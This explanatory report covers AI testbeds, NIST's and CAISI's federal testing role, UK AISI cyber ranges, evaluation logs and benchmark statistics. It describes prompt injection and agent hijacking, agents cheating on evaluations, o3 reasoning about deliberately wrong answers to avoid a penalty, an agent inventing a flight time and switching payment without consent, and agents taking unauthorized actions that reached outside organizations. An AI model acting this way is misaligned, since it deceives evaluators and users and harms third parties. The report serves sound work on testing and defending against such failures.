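# Testbeds and Federal Testing Capacity for AI Systems: The Role of NIST

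## What is an AI testbed, and what does NIST do?

An AI testbed is a controlled setting in which people run an artificial intelligence (AI) system under repeatable conditions and score what it does. Companies, universities and governments all run them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Department of Commerce, does much of the civilian federal work of this kind. A small center within NIST tests the most capable models, sometimes before their developers release them. The center has had three names, and this report uses the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST calls the whole process of checking an AI system testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

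The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. This includes both chatbots and programs that sort X-rays. Most of the current debate about federal testing concerns two narrower groups, frontier models and AI agents. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot's mistakes are usually limited to bad text, but an agent can mistakenly delete a folder or pay the wrong account, so testers now build whole simulated workplaces instead of lists of questions.

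### The parts of a testbed

NIST (2026) describes one such workplace in slides prepared for its advisory committee in March. CAISI staff built a replica of Google's office suite from scratch and used language models to generate thousands of realistic user files for it. They wanted to study agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

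In that setup, the agent is the *system under test*. This includes the model and the standing instructions, tools and safety filters around it, since they all change its behavior. Testers therefore have to record exactly which combination they ran. CAISI explained in a May 2026 release that developers frequently give the government models with reduced or removed safeguards. Tests of these models show what they can do, but are much weaker evidence of how the public version, with its filters on, will respond to users.

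The *tasks* are the jobs the testers give the agent. In a made-up example, the user wants a summary of the week's email, and one message includes an instruction to send the address book to an outside account. The *environment* is everything the agent can see and act on, which here is the replica suite with its inbox and files.

*Scoring* is the rule that turns what happened into a result, and testers should ideally set it before the run. Here they need two scores, one for whether the agent wrote the summary and one for whether it sent out the address book. They need the first because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on the second.

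*Records* are the log of every message, file and action, together with the model version and settings, so that someone else can rerun the test or dispute the score. Evaluators also need the log of each step to tell whether an agent passed a test legitimately or cheated. According to the same slides, CAISI has published research on how agents attempt to cheat on standardized evaluations to score higher.

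*Isolation* separates the test from the outside world. The outside account in the example must not connect to anything outside the test, or a failed test could cause a real leak. The agent must also be unable to reach the answers, which may be on a public website.

### Benchmarks, red teams and field trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred mathematics problems with an answer key, though people often use the word for the whole testbed. Anyone can copy a benchmark and run it on their own machines. A testbed may contain many benchmarks, and adds the environment, the records and the isolation. Because a benchmark's tasks are fixed, scores from different models can be compared. Fixed tasks are a weakness wherever an opponent is involved, however, since a real attacker who fails will try something else. According to NIST's slides, security benchmarks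 often overestimate how well a model holds up against attackers who adapt.

Red-teaming addresses that weakness. In a red-team exercise, people or programs act as attackers and look for ways to make a system fail, changing their approach as they learn. A good red team can prove that a failure exists, but it is worse at showing how common the failure is or whether one model is safer than another, because a different team on a different day would have tried different things.

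With its automated red-teaming system, CAISI is trying to turn red-teaming into a measurement. The system uses an evolutionary search algorithm, which generally works by trying a batch of attacks, keeping the most effective, producing variations on those and repeating. It measures how much effort the search needs before an attack succeeds. The same search can run against every model, so the results can be compared, which makes the red team one component of a testbed.

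A field trial, by contrast, gives up control for realism. People use the system in their actual jobs while researchers observe. Only a field trial can reveal that nurses ignore a warning box or that office staff paste confidential text into the wrong window. But researchers can't repeat the trial under identical conditions, and any harm falls on real people. In March 2026, NIST was designing pilot projects with manufacturers and cybersecurity firms, partly to find out whether AI raises productivity in those industries. These projects are closer to field trials than to controlled tests.

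### The crash-test comparison

Car crash tests are a familiar example of government testing, and an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), compares them with AI testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and measures what the collision does to the dummies. The car roughly corresponds to the system under test, the wall and track to the environment, and the readings from the dummy's instruments to the score.

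Generalizing from a test of an AI system is usually harder than generalizing from a crash test. The cars on sale are practically identical to the one tested, and cars crash in a limited number of known ways. A developer may update a general-purpose model a few weeks after its evaluation, and people will use it for tasks no tester listed, such as preparing a tax return, answering a chemistry question or administering a server. A good result in the simulated office is evidence about office work with that version of the model and those tools. How far it applies beyond that has to be established separately.

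The highway agency also prescribes national safety standards based on its data, which NIST has no legal power to do.

### A laboratory without a rulebook

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Its older work is in physical measurement. It calibrates instruments, accredits testing laboratories and supplies reference materials, samples with certified properties that laboratories use to check their equipment. It has no general power to regulate and cannot, on its own authority, ban the sale of a product, including an AI model. Its influence comes from others using its measurements and publications, sometimes because a law or contract requires them to.

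Measurements are one of the three kinds of product NIST makes for AI. They include both test results and the methods used to get them. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does part of this work. It runs programs that evaluate generated text, images, video and code, as well as the effects of AI systems in use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concentrates on frontier models and agents.

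NIST also writes guidelines. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. A more technical guideline, which was in draft in early 2026, advises evaluators on making automated tests valid, transparent and reproducible. Companion documents cover statistics and monitoring after release.

Finally, NIST gives technical support to standards development, which private-sector bodies lead in the United States. Its recent contribution is the "zero draft", an early text that it develops with interested parties and then submits to a standards body. By March 2026 it had published outlines of two zero drafts, one on TEVV and one on how to document datasets and models.

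NIST's work on a subject can move from one kind of product to another. NIST already runs an evaluation program for tools that detect deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST consider turning that program into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark for forensic examiners. Examiners currently have no standardized American guidance and limited trust in the available tools. As of March, NIST planned to consult forensic experts, identify the gaps and release a first kit of tools, data and a benchmark system in September 2026.

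The Action Plan also shows that NIST, a measurement laboratory, is subject to policy direction. It names NIST in more than 25 of its recommended actions. Some are purely technical, but others are not, such as removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework, or testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

Outside organizations contribute through the NIST AI Consortium, which grew to more than 280 members, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) lists six task groups, whose subjects include evaluation methods, chemical and biological security, and the draft standard on testing. The consortium's achievements are hard to judge because, as FedScoop noted in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not released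 any records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### CAISI and its three names

The Biden administration created the center as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in 2024 according to FedScoop. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety". It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), between August and October 12, 2026. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) still used CAISI in August, and *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (CNA) used the longer name on October 12.

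Federal documents have used "super intelligence" or "SI" where others write "AI" since Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, which very probably prompted the change. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order in full. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology, not the hypothetical machine far more capable than humans that researchers call superintelligence. This report continues to use "AI".

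The center's current duties, as set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, are these:

- to develop guidelines and best practices with the rest of NIST for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
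- to assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems are in use and how the international competition stands;
- to look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control);
- to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on test methods and on the tests themselves;
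- to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, and to help secure American dominance of international standards.

The agreements and standards on this list are both voluntary, which fits a center inside a laboratory that does not regulate. The risks named are weapons and hacking. Loss of control over agents, a large part of the public alarm in fall 2026, is not named, though "such as" leaves room for it. The last duty is advocacy. Measuring the dangers of American models could conflict with arguing abroad against regulating them, even if in practice different people do the two jobs.

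### Why a government would test at all

Developers already test their own models, with more staff and far better access than any agency has. The first argument for government testing as well is independence, since a developer stands to lose money if its own test delays a release. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said in the CAISI release that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI, though he was hardly a neutral judge of his center's importance. The second argument is that some tests require secret knowledge. A company cannot easily check whether its model has reproduced a classified weapons design or attack technique, because it may not know what the secret is. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings, with experts from several agencies taking part. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security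 Agency is also to use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers may ask whether a model is likely to qualify, but they can hardly settle the matter with their own tests. The third argument is comparability. Each company picks its own tasks and settings, and none has much reason to run a rival's model fairly. CAISI can put American and Chinese models through the same attacks, so that buyers and officials can compare the results. The argument from secret knowledge seems the hardest to rebut, since a good private auditor could in principle supply independence and comparability.

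One objection to federal testing is delay. A model may be the best in its field for only a few months, and a three-month review uses up much of that time. The White House seems to have given this some weight. GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models* reports that an earlier draft of the June order gave the government a preview of up to 90 days, which the signed version cut to 30. A second objection is duplication. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes voluntary commitments that leading developers signed in September 2026 to internal evaluations, independent outside audits and board oversight, and a federal test of the same capabilities might only repeat that work. (This depends on the audits being good, and the administration has not said how it will monitor them.) The more serious worry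 is premature rules. Methods for testing agents are young, and legislators or procurement officers could easily turn a government test into a requirement, whether or not it measures anything important. President Trump opened the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". In September his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Yet the June order also asks developers to hand over models before release, so the administration accepts that the government should test models but objects to compulsion.

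## What must a testbed contain to expose each kind of AI failure?

Every testbed has tasks, an environment, scoring, records and isolation, but what these consist of depends on the failure the testers are looking for. AI failures fall roughly into six kinds, and testing for most of them requires some equipment that the others don't.

### Six kinds of failure

A testbed needs the least to expose errors in ordinary work, such as a wrong refund or a bug in a program. Testers recreate the job with its files and rules, then compare the agent's result with one that people who know the job have agreed on in advance. For service work, the testbed also needs simulated customers. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) prints scripts for simulated airline customers, including Omar Davis, who is short of money, wants all his business-class flights downgraded, and is "emotional and a bit angry" but willing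 to cooperate. Agreeing on the right result can be difficult. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of SWE-Bench, a popular coding benchmark, showing that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed its automatic tests.

A system may also do well in one setup and fail when conditions change. Testers can expose this by running the same task twice, changing one thing, such as the age of the data or the temper of the customer, and measuring the drop in score. They need several versions of one environment and a way to restore each to its exact starting state. Live websites are unsuitable because they change on their own. Kirgis and colleagues found a weakness of this kind using τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo looked about equal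 by the usual score, but on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The sample is small, and both models are old.

To expose prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions for an AI agent to follow, a testbed must include an attacker, as CAISI's replica office suite does. Testers recognize the failure when the agent does something the user never asked for and they can use the log to trace that action to the attacker's text. Ordinary security monitoring is a poor substitute for such a log. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that monitoring networks and logins may miss prompt injection.

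To test for dangerous help with cyberattacks, testers give the model a simulated network to break into, since it may carry out the attack itself. In chemistry and biology, the main worry is that the model will help a person do harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, has tested for this. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from AISI's parent ministry, AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The laboratory result reflects the actual danger more closely, since someone who knows the science may still fail at the procedure. It is also much more expensive to obtain, because a convincing test needs a laboratory, harmless stand-ins for the dangerous procedures, and a comparison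 group working without the model.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on October 16, 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Making an unauthorized payment or contacting outsiders would count. An action that results from a prompt injection would not, because the agencies treat it as instructed by the attacker. To look for control incidents, testers have to give the agent an opportunity to cause one, such as a long task with an obstacle and a forbidden way around it. They then compare the log with a written statement of what the agent was allowed to do. The log should include the agent's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found OpenAI's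 o3 model reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Judged by its score alone, o3 would have appeared not to know much physics.

Some harms appear only when a system is used with people or machinery. To find harms involving people, testers eventually need a field trial, ideally with a comparison group that works without the system. Simulated people cost less, but they make mistakes. In τ-Bench Airline, one simulated customer confused the direction of a flight and another canceled a booking instead of asking for a certificate. For machinery, a command that looks sensible on a screen may damage a pump, so testers can try commands safely by connecting a real controller to a simulated plant.

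| Failure | What testers recreate | How they recognize it | Special equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary work | The job, its files and its rules | Result differs from one experts agreed on | Answer key or expert reviewers |
| Breakdown when conditions change | The same job with one thing altered | Score drops between versions | Several restorable versions |
| Planted instructions | A legitimate request and an attacker's text | Agent carries out the attacker's request | Replica apps, dummy accounts, adaptive attacks |
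| Dangerous help | A network to attack, or laboratory work | Model completes the attack, or helped novices do better | Cyber range or laboratory, unguarded model |
| Uninstructed actions | A long task with a forbidden shortcut | Log departs from the written scope | Strong isolation, decoys, reasoning logs |
| Harm in use | A workplace or a machine | People or equipment fare worse than without the system | Volunteers, real controllers, time |

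### Access to the model

How much testers can learn also depends on the access the developer gives them. Through the *public interface*, they use the model as customers do, with its filters on. This access is suitable for testing the filters. DSIT reports that AISI's red team once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules but several hours with a later generation, an improvement of about 40 times. Testers who want to measure what the model can do need a different version. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which AISI was underestimating models because they sometimes refused the task and the scoring counted a refusal as inability.

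The developer can supply a version of its model with the safeguards removed. AISI used such versions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Testers can learn more by running the model both with and without safeguards than by running either version alone, because the difference between the two scores measures how much the safeguards stop.

The deepest level is the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. With these, testers can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal workings, and retrain it to see whether a determined user could strip out its safeguards. They can also keep their test questions from the developer. This helps testbeds that rely on secret test data, such as AITE, which NIST launched in July 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). But the testers must then supply the computers and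 protect the weights from theft.

Testers need a secure room, with cleared staff and computers that have no outside connection, to handle model weights, classified questions and hazardous laboratory instructions. Testers without one can still do a lot of testing for other kinds of failure, such as checking a customer-service agent, which requires no secret information.

### "The Last Ones", a network built for attack

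A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practice attacks without touching real systems. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network and, according to The Decoder, has around 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts without passwords and must reach a protected database. AISI divided this attack into 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the scoring groups these steps into nine milestones, so an agent that gets halfway scores higher than one that never gets started.

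AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that, for a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on over a third and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Such baselines let AISI describe a model's score in terms outsiders can understand, for example that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. But only six tasks in that set take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. The human comparison is therefore weakest for long tasks, where the newest models differ most from older ones.

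Before April 2026, no model had completed "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so that month in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, but a later AISI post gives 3 of 10. That post also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. Testers who record only a model's name would miss this second Mythos result, because the name had not changed.

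The newer Mythos also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which covers industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed this range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A pass-or-fail result alone would have encouraged that wrong conclusion.

"The Last Ones" had no defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The completions therefore show that models can take over small, weakly defended networks once they have a way in, but provide little evidence about well-defended ones. The results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the models were still improving as they approached that limit, so a test that allowed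 a tenth as many tokens would have made them look less capable.

AISI responded to the missing defenses with a harder range, "Zero Energy", which had stronger security and in which the designers left no deliberate way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

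This result deserves a little less weight because a setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, and because the range had automatic protection but nobody monitoring it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Still, a perfect score leaves no room to measure further improvement, so AISI will need a harder test for the next model.

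GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and twelve runs cost around $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is very little compared with the five months of work that AISI staff and an outside security company put into the range. For this kind of test, the scarce resource seems to be people who can build realistic networks faster than models learn to defeat them.

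### The right flight, booked the wrong way

Logs are just as important in mundane tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of flight booking in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Earlier methods, he said, checked only whether the agent had booked the correct flight, so an agent could pass despite making a "huge mistake" that shows up only in the full set of steps. Kapoor also coauthored the paper by Kirgis and colleagues on what those steps should include.

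*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) documents a case from a simulated airline in which the benchmark gave an agent full marks despite its errors. A customer asked to move a trip to the cheapest economy flight on the following day. The agent, running on Kimi-K2-Thinking, found a flight and changed the reservation. But it told the customer that the flight left at 5:00 PM, a time it had made up, and a real customer might have missed the plane as a result. It also offered to accept a travel certificate, which the airline's policy did not allow for changes, and then switched the payment to a gift card without asking.

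A testbed that catches this needs a simulated airline with a database of flights, fares, reservations and payment methods. It also needs booking tools, a written company policy, and a simulated customer who knows only what a real customer would know. The tools should reject whatever the real ones reject, such as a certificate used to pay for a change, because testers also want to see how an agent recovers from a rejection. The customer's script should include a payment preference so that testers can check whether the agent ignores it. Before each run, the testers restore the database to the same state.

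The log follows the scheme of Kirgis and colleagues. It starts with everything the agent received, including the policy, the tools and any instructions from the model's developer. It then records each message, each piece of reasoning, each tool call with its exact details, and each reply or error returned. It ends with the final result, the scoring rules and the scorer's decision, since scorers make mistakes too.

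A run passes only if it meets four conditions:

- the final database shows the right flight, passenger, fare and payment method, and nothing else has changed;
- every fact the agent gave the customer matched the database at the time;
- the customer agreed to the exact details before each change or charge;
- the agent neither did nor offered anything the policy forbids.

The Kimi run would probably meet the first condition, since its final result passed the benchmark. It would fail the second because of the departure time, the third because of the gift card and the fourth because of the certificate. Testers should also report how serious each failure was, since an airline would treat an unauthorized charge differently from a clumsy apology.

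The first condition is harder to write than it looks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated passenger who complains about a delay, under a rule that can be read as granting compensation only to people who change or cancel their flight. In one run, GPT-5 followed that reading, changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate, the same amount as in the answer key. The run scored zero because the answer key had the flights unchanged. Two people who read the rules separately before the test would have a fair chance of spotting such an ambiguity.

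Ambiguities like this are common. Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Without these tasks, the average share that models got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The size of this increase calls for some caution because they began their search with tasks that almost every model failed, and removing those was bound to raise the average. But they checked each task by hand, and a separate team at Amazon agreed with them on 41 of the 50.

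Reading thousands of logs by hand is impractical, so testers increasingly have language models do it. When Kirgis and colleagues had two models search for the flawed tasks, GPT-5 found 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but both also flagged many tasks that had no flaws. The models are therefore useful for a first pass, with a person checking the tasks they flag.

Kirgis and colleagues argue, against the objection that only outcomes count, that a test should predict what an agent will do next time, under slightly different conditions. Checking that the customer got onto the right plane is therefore not enough. An agent that switches payment methods without asking may cause no problem for one customer, but may spend a gift card that the next customer wanted to save.

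### Keeping the test inside the testbed

During 2026, several tests of advanced agents affected outside organizations. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October of unauthorized actions by agents in training or evaluation. About half of the incidents reached outside parties, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Australian government health portal. He puts the true number of incidents at over 80, though this is his own tally and his company sells security products.

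Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model told this has some reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Testers therefore have to disconnect the machines from the internet and check that they are offline, whatever the models are told. AISI ran "Zero Energy" with the internet off, so although its own setup error gave the models a head start, the error harmed nobody outside the test.

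Testers also need to notice when something has gone wrong. According to the same article, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and no one detected it for 72 days.

The voluntary October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Before a test, evaluators should give the agent only the access its task requires, on single-use machines. Any network access should go through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved destinations. The agencies tell evaluators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so one barrier is not enough. Evaluators should also attack their own controls before trusting them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the test should start only if senior leadership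 is satisfied with the level of risk.

While the test runs, evaluators should monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. They should also plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. If an incident occurs, affected runs should stop automatically and similar agents should pause, according to the National Law Review's summary. The evaluators should preserve the evidence, including the model weights if an investigation needs them. Preserving evidence is especially important for AI because a model may behave differently the next time, and investigators may be unable to reproduce the incident. Before restarting, the evaluators should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should notify everyone whose systems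 the agent compromised, including those it only passed through. They are also asked to share details with CAISI and NSA.

The Mitiga co-founder objects that the practices leave out prompt injection and are written for the laboratories rather than for their victims. Leaving out prompt injection is reasonable for measurement, since an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions needs a different fix from one that exceeds its task on its own, but the distinction doesn't matter to a company whose data has leaked. His more practical complaint is that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. The outside services that issue them keep their own records, which would be harder for an agent to tamper with.

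Strict isolation also makes some tests less realistic. An agent that books travel needs websites to visit, and one that handles email needs people to write to. If evaluators block access to real websites and people, they have to build replacements good enough that the agent behaves as it would outside the testbed. This is a large part of why a serious testbed takes months to build.

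## When can a test result be trusted?

Even a well-isolated testbed can produce a misleading score. The system may have had a lucky or unlucky series of runs, or the test may have measured something other than what the testers intended. Testers can estimate the effect of luck with ordinary statistics, but to find out whether the test measured the wrong thing, they have to examine the tasks, the logs and whatever they can learn about the model's training.

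### One score, two questions

Suppose a model gets 60% of a benchmark's questions right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things this score might mean. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on exactly these questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that could have been in the benchmark. A company needs benchmark accuracy to tell which of two models handled last month's customer complaints better, and generalized accuracy to predict how a model will handle next month's.

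The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs. Say the testers ask Q questions K times each, and let p be the model's chance of success on a given question. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. For the fixed set of questions it is

√( E[p(1−p)] / (QK) )

and for the wider population of questions it is

√( Var(p)/Q + E[p(1−p)] / (QK) )

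where E means the average over the questions and Var(p) is the variance of p, which measures how much p differs from one question to the next.

The term E[p(1−p)]/(QK) appears in both formulas and reflects the model's inconsistency. A model that usually gets a question right will sometimes get it wrong, and more tries average this out. Var(p)/Q reflects the choice of questions, since another selection might have included more hard ones. Extra tries don't shrink this term, because repeating a question provides no information about questions that weren't on the test.

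For example, suppose a model tries each of 100 questions five times, with a 0.9 chance of success on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. The expected score is 60%. On the easy questions p(1−p) is 0.09 and on the hard ones 0.21, which averages 0.15. Dividing by the 500 answers gives 0.0003, and the square root of that is about 0.017, so the standard error for the fixed set is 1.7 percentage points. For the population, every p is 0.3 away from the average, so Var(p) is 0.09, and dividing by 100 questions gives 0.0009. Adding the earlier 0.0003 and taking the square root gives about 0.035, or 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 57% to 63% for these questions, but from 53% to 67% for all questions like them.

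The same model would give these standard errors under other designs:

| Design | Total answers | Standard error, fixed set | Standard error, population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 5 tries | 500 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 questions, 50 tries | 5,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 questions, 1 try | 500 | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 400 questions, 5 tries | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |

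Ten times as many tries at each question barely improve the estimate for the population. Spreading the same 500 answers over 500 questions improves it a lot and takes no more computing, but someone has to write 400 more good questions. For an agent test, where each task may need its own files and accounts, creating the extra tasks could be most of the work.

The distinction matters most when testers compare models. If a rival scored 66% with similar standard errors, it would be clearly better on the fixed set. For the population of questions, the gap could easily be due to chance, unless the two models tend to fail on the same questions, because an unlucky selection would then lower both scores similarly. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who reads only a ranking can't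 tell whether the models differ significantly on both measures or only on the benchmark.

The population formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the population, which they rarely are. Benchmark authors use the questions they can find or afford to write. The 3.5 points in the example cover random variation in which questions were chosen, but not the possibility that they came from an unrepresentative source.

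### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues propose analyzing results with *generalized linear mixed models* (GLMMs), which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), equals the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, so the results also help estimate performance on other questions of the same kind.

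Statisticians use mixed-effects models in other fields where they have to generalize from a few groups of similar observations. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes their use in military trials, where performance varies from day to day. The models account for this variation and let analysts generalize beyond the few days they observed.

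NIST tried GLMMs on the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages, but the confidence intervals were narrower. The analysis also estimated how hard each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. A question that is unexpectedly hard for every model may have a wrong answer in the key, so testers can use the difficulty estimates to pick questions to reread.

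Unlike an average score, GLMMs can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, they did much better on some questions than on others but were fairly consistent when asked the same question again. Their success varied less between questions on the fallacies, but they were less consistent when a question was repeated. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would therefore probably help more with the fallacies.

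The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The bell curve would fit the worked example above poorly, because the questions fall into two clumps with nothing in between. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs require more assumptions about the data than ordinary averages do, though analysts can check some of them.

### Ruling out rare failures

For a failure such as an agent deleting a customer's records, the average score matters less than whether the failure ever happens. If it happens with probability r in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1−r)ⁿ, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. Testers who have seen n clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one of them fails.

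This gets expensive for agents. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's "Zero Energy" range is $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still means a thousand failures a day if people use an agent a million times a day.

The calculation also requires the runs to be independent, and often they aren't. Testers may reach 3,000 runs by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the agent always fails in certain situations and never in others, the repetitions add nothing. The testers have seen only 30 scenarios without a failure, so the bound is 3/30, or 10%. Generating thousands of tasks from one template causes the same problem, because all the tasks omit whatever the template's author didn't think of.

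Test data is usually grouped at several levels. The UK AI Security Institute describes repetitions grouped within questions, and questions within subjects, and warns that conventional analysis can lead testers to over- or underestimate a model's capabilities. A more elaborate statistical model can account for groups the testers know about, but it can't do much about an attacker, who will look for a situation in which the agent fails and use it every time.

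### Tasks that models have already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. The model may then score well by recalling that material, and the score will overestimate how well it performs on new tasks.

SWE-bench Verified was particularly exposed to this. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real bug in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the bug report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its solution. The projects are public, and many developers train their models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used GPT-5 to probe three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash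 Preview reproduced the exact lines that a repair had changed when given only the task's identification number.

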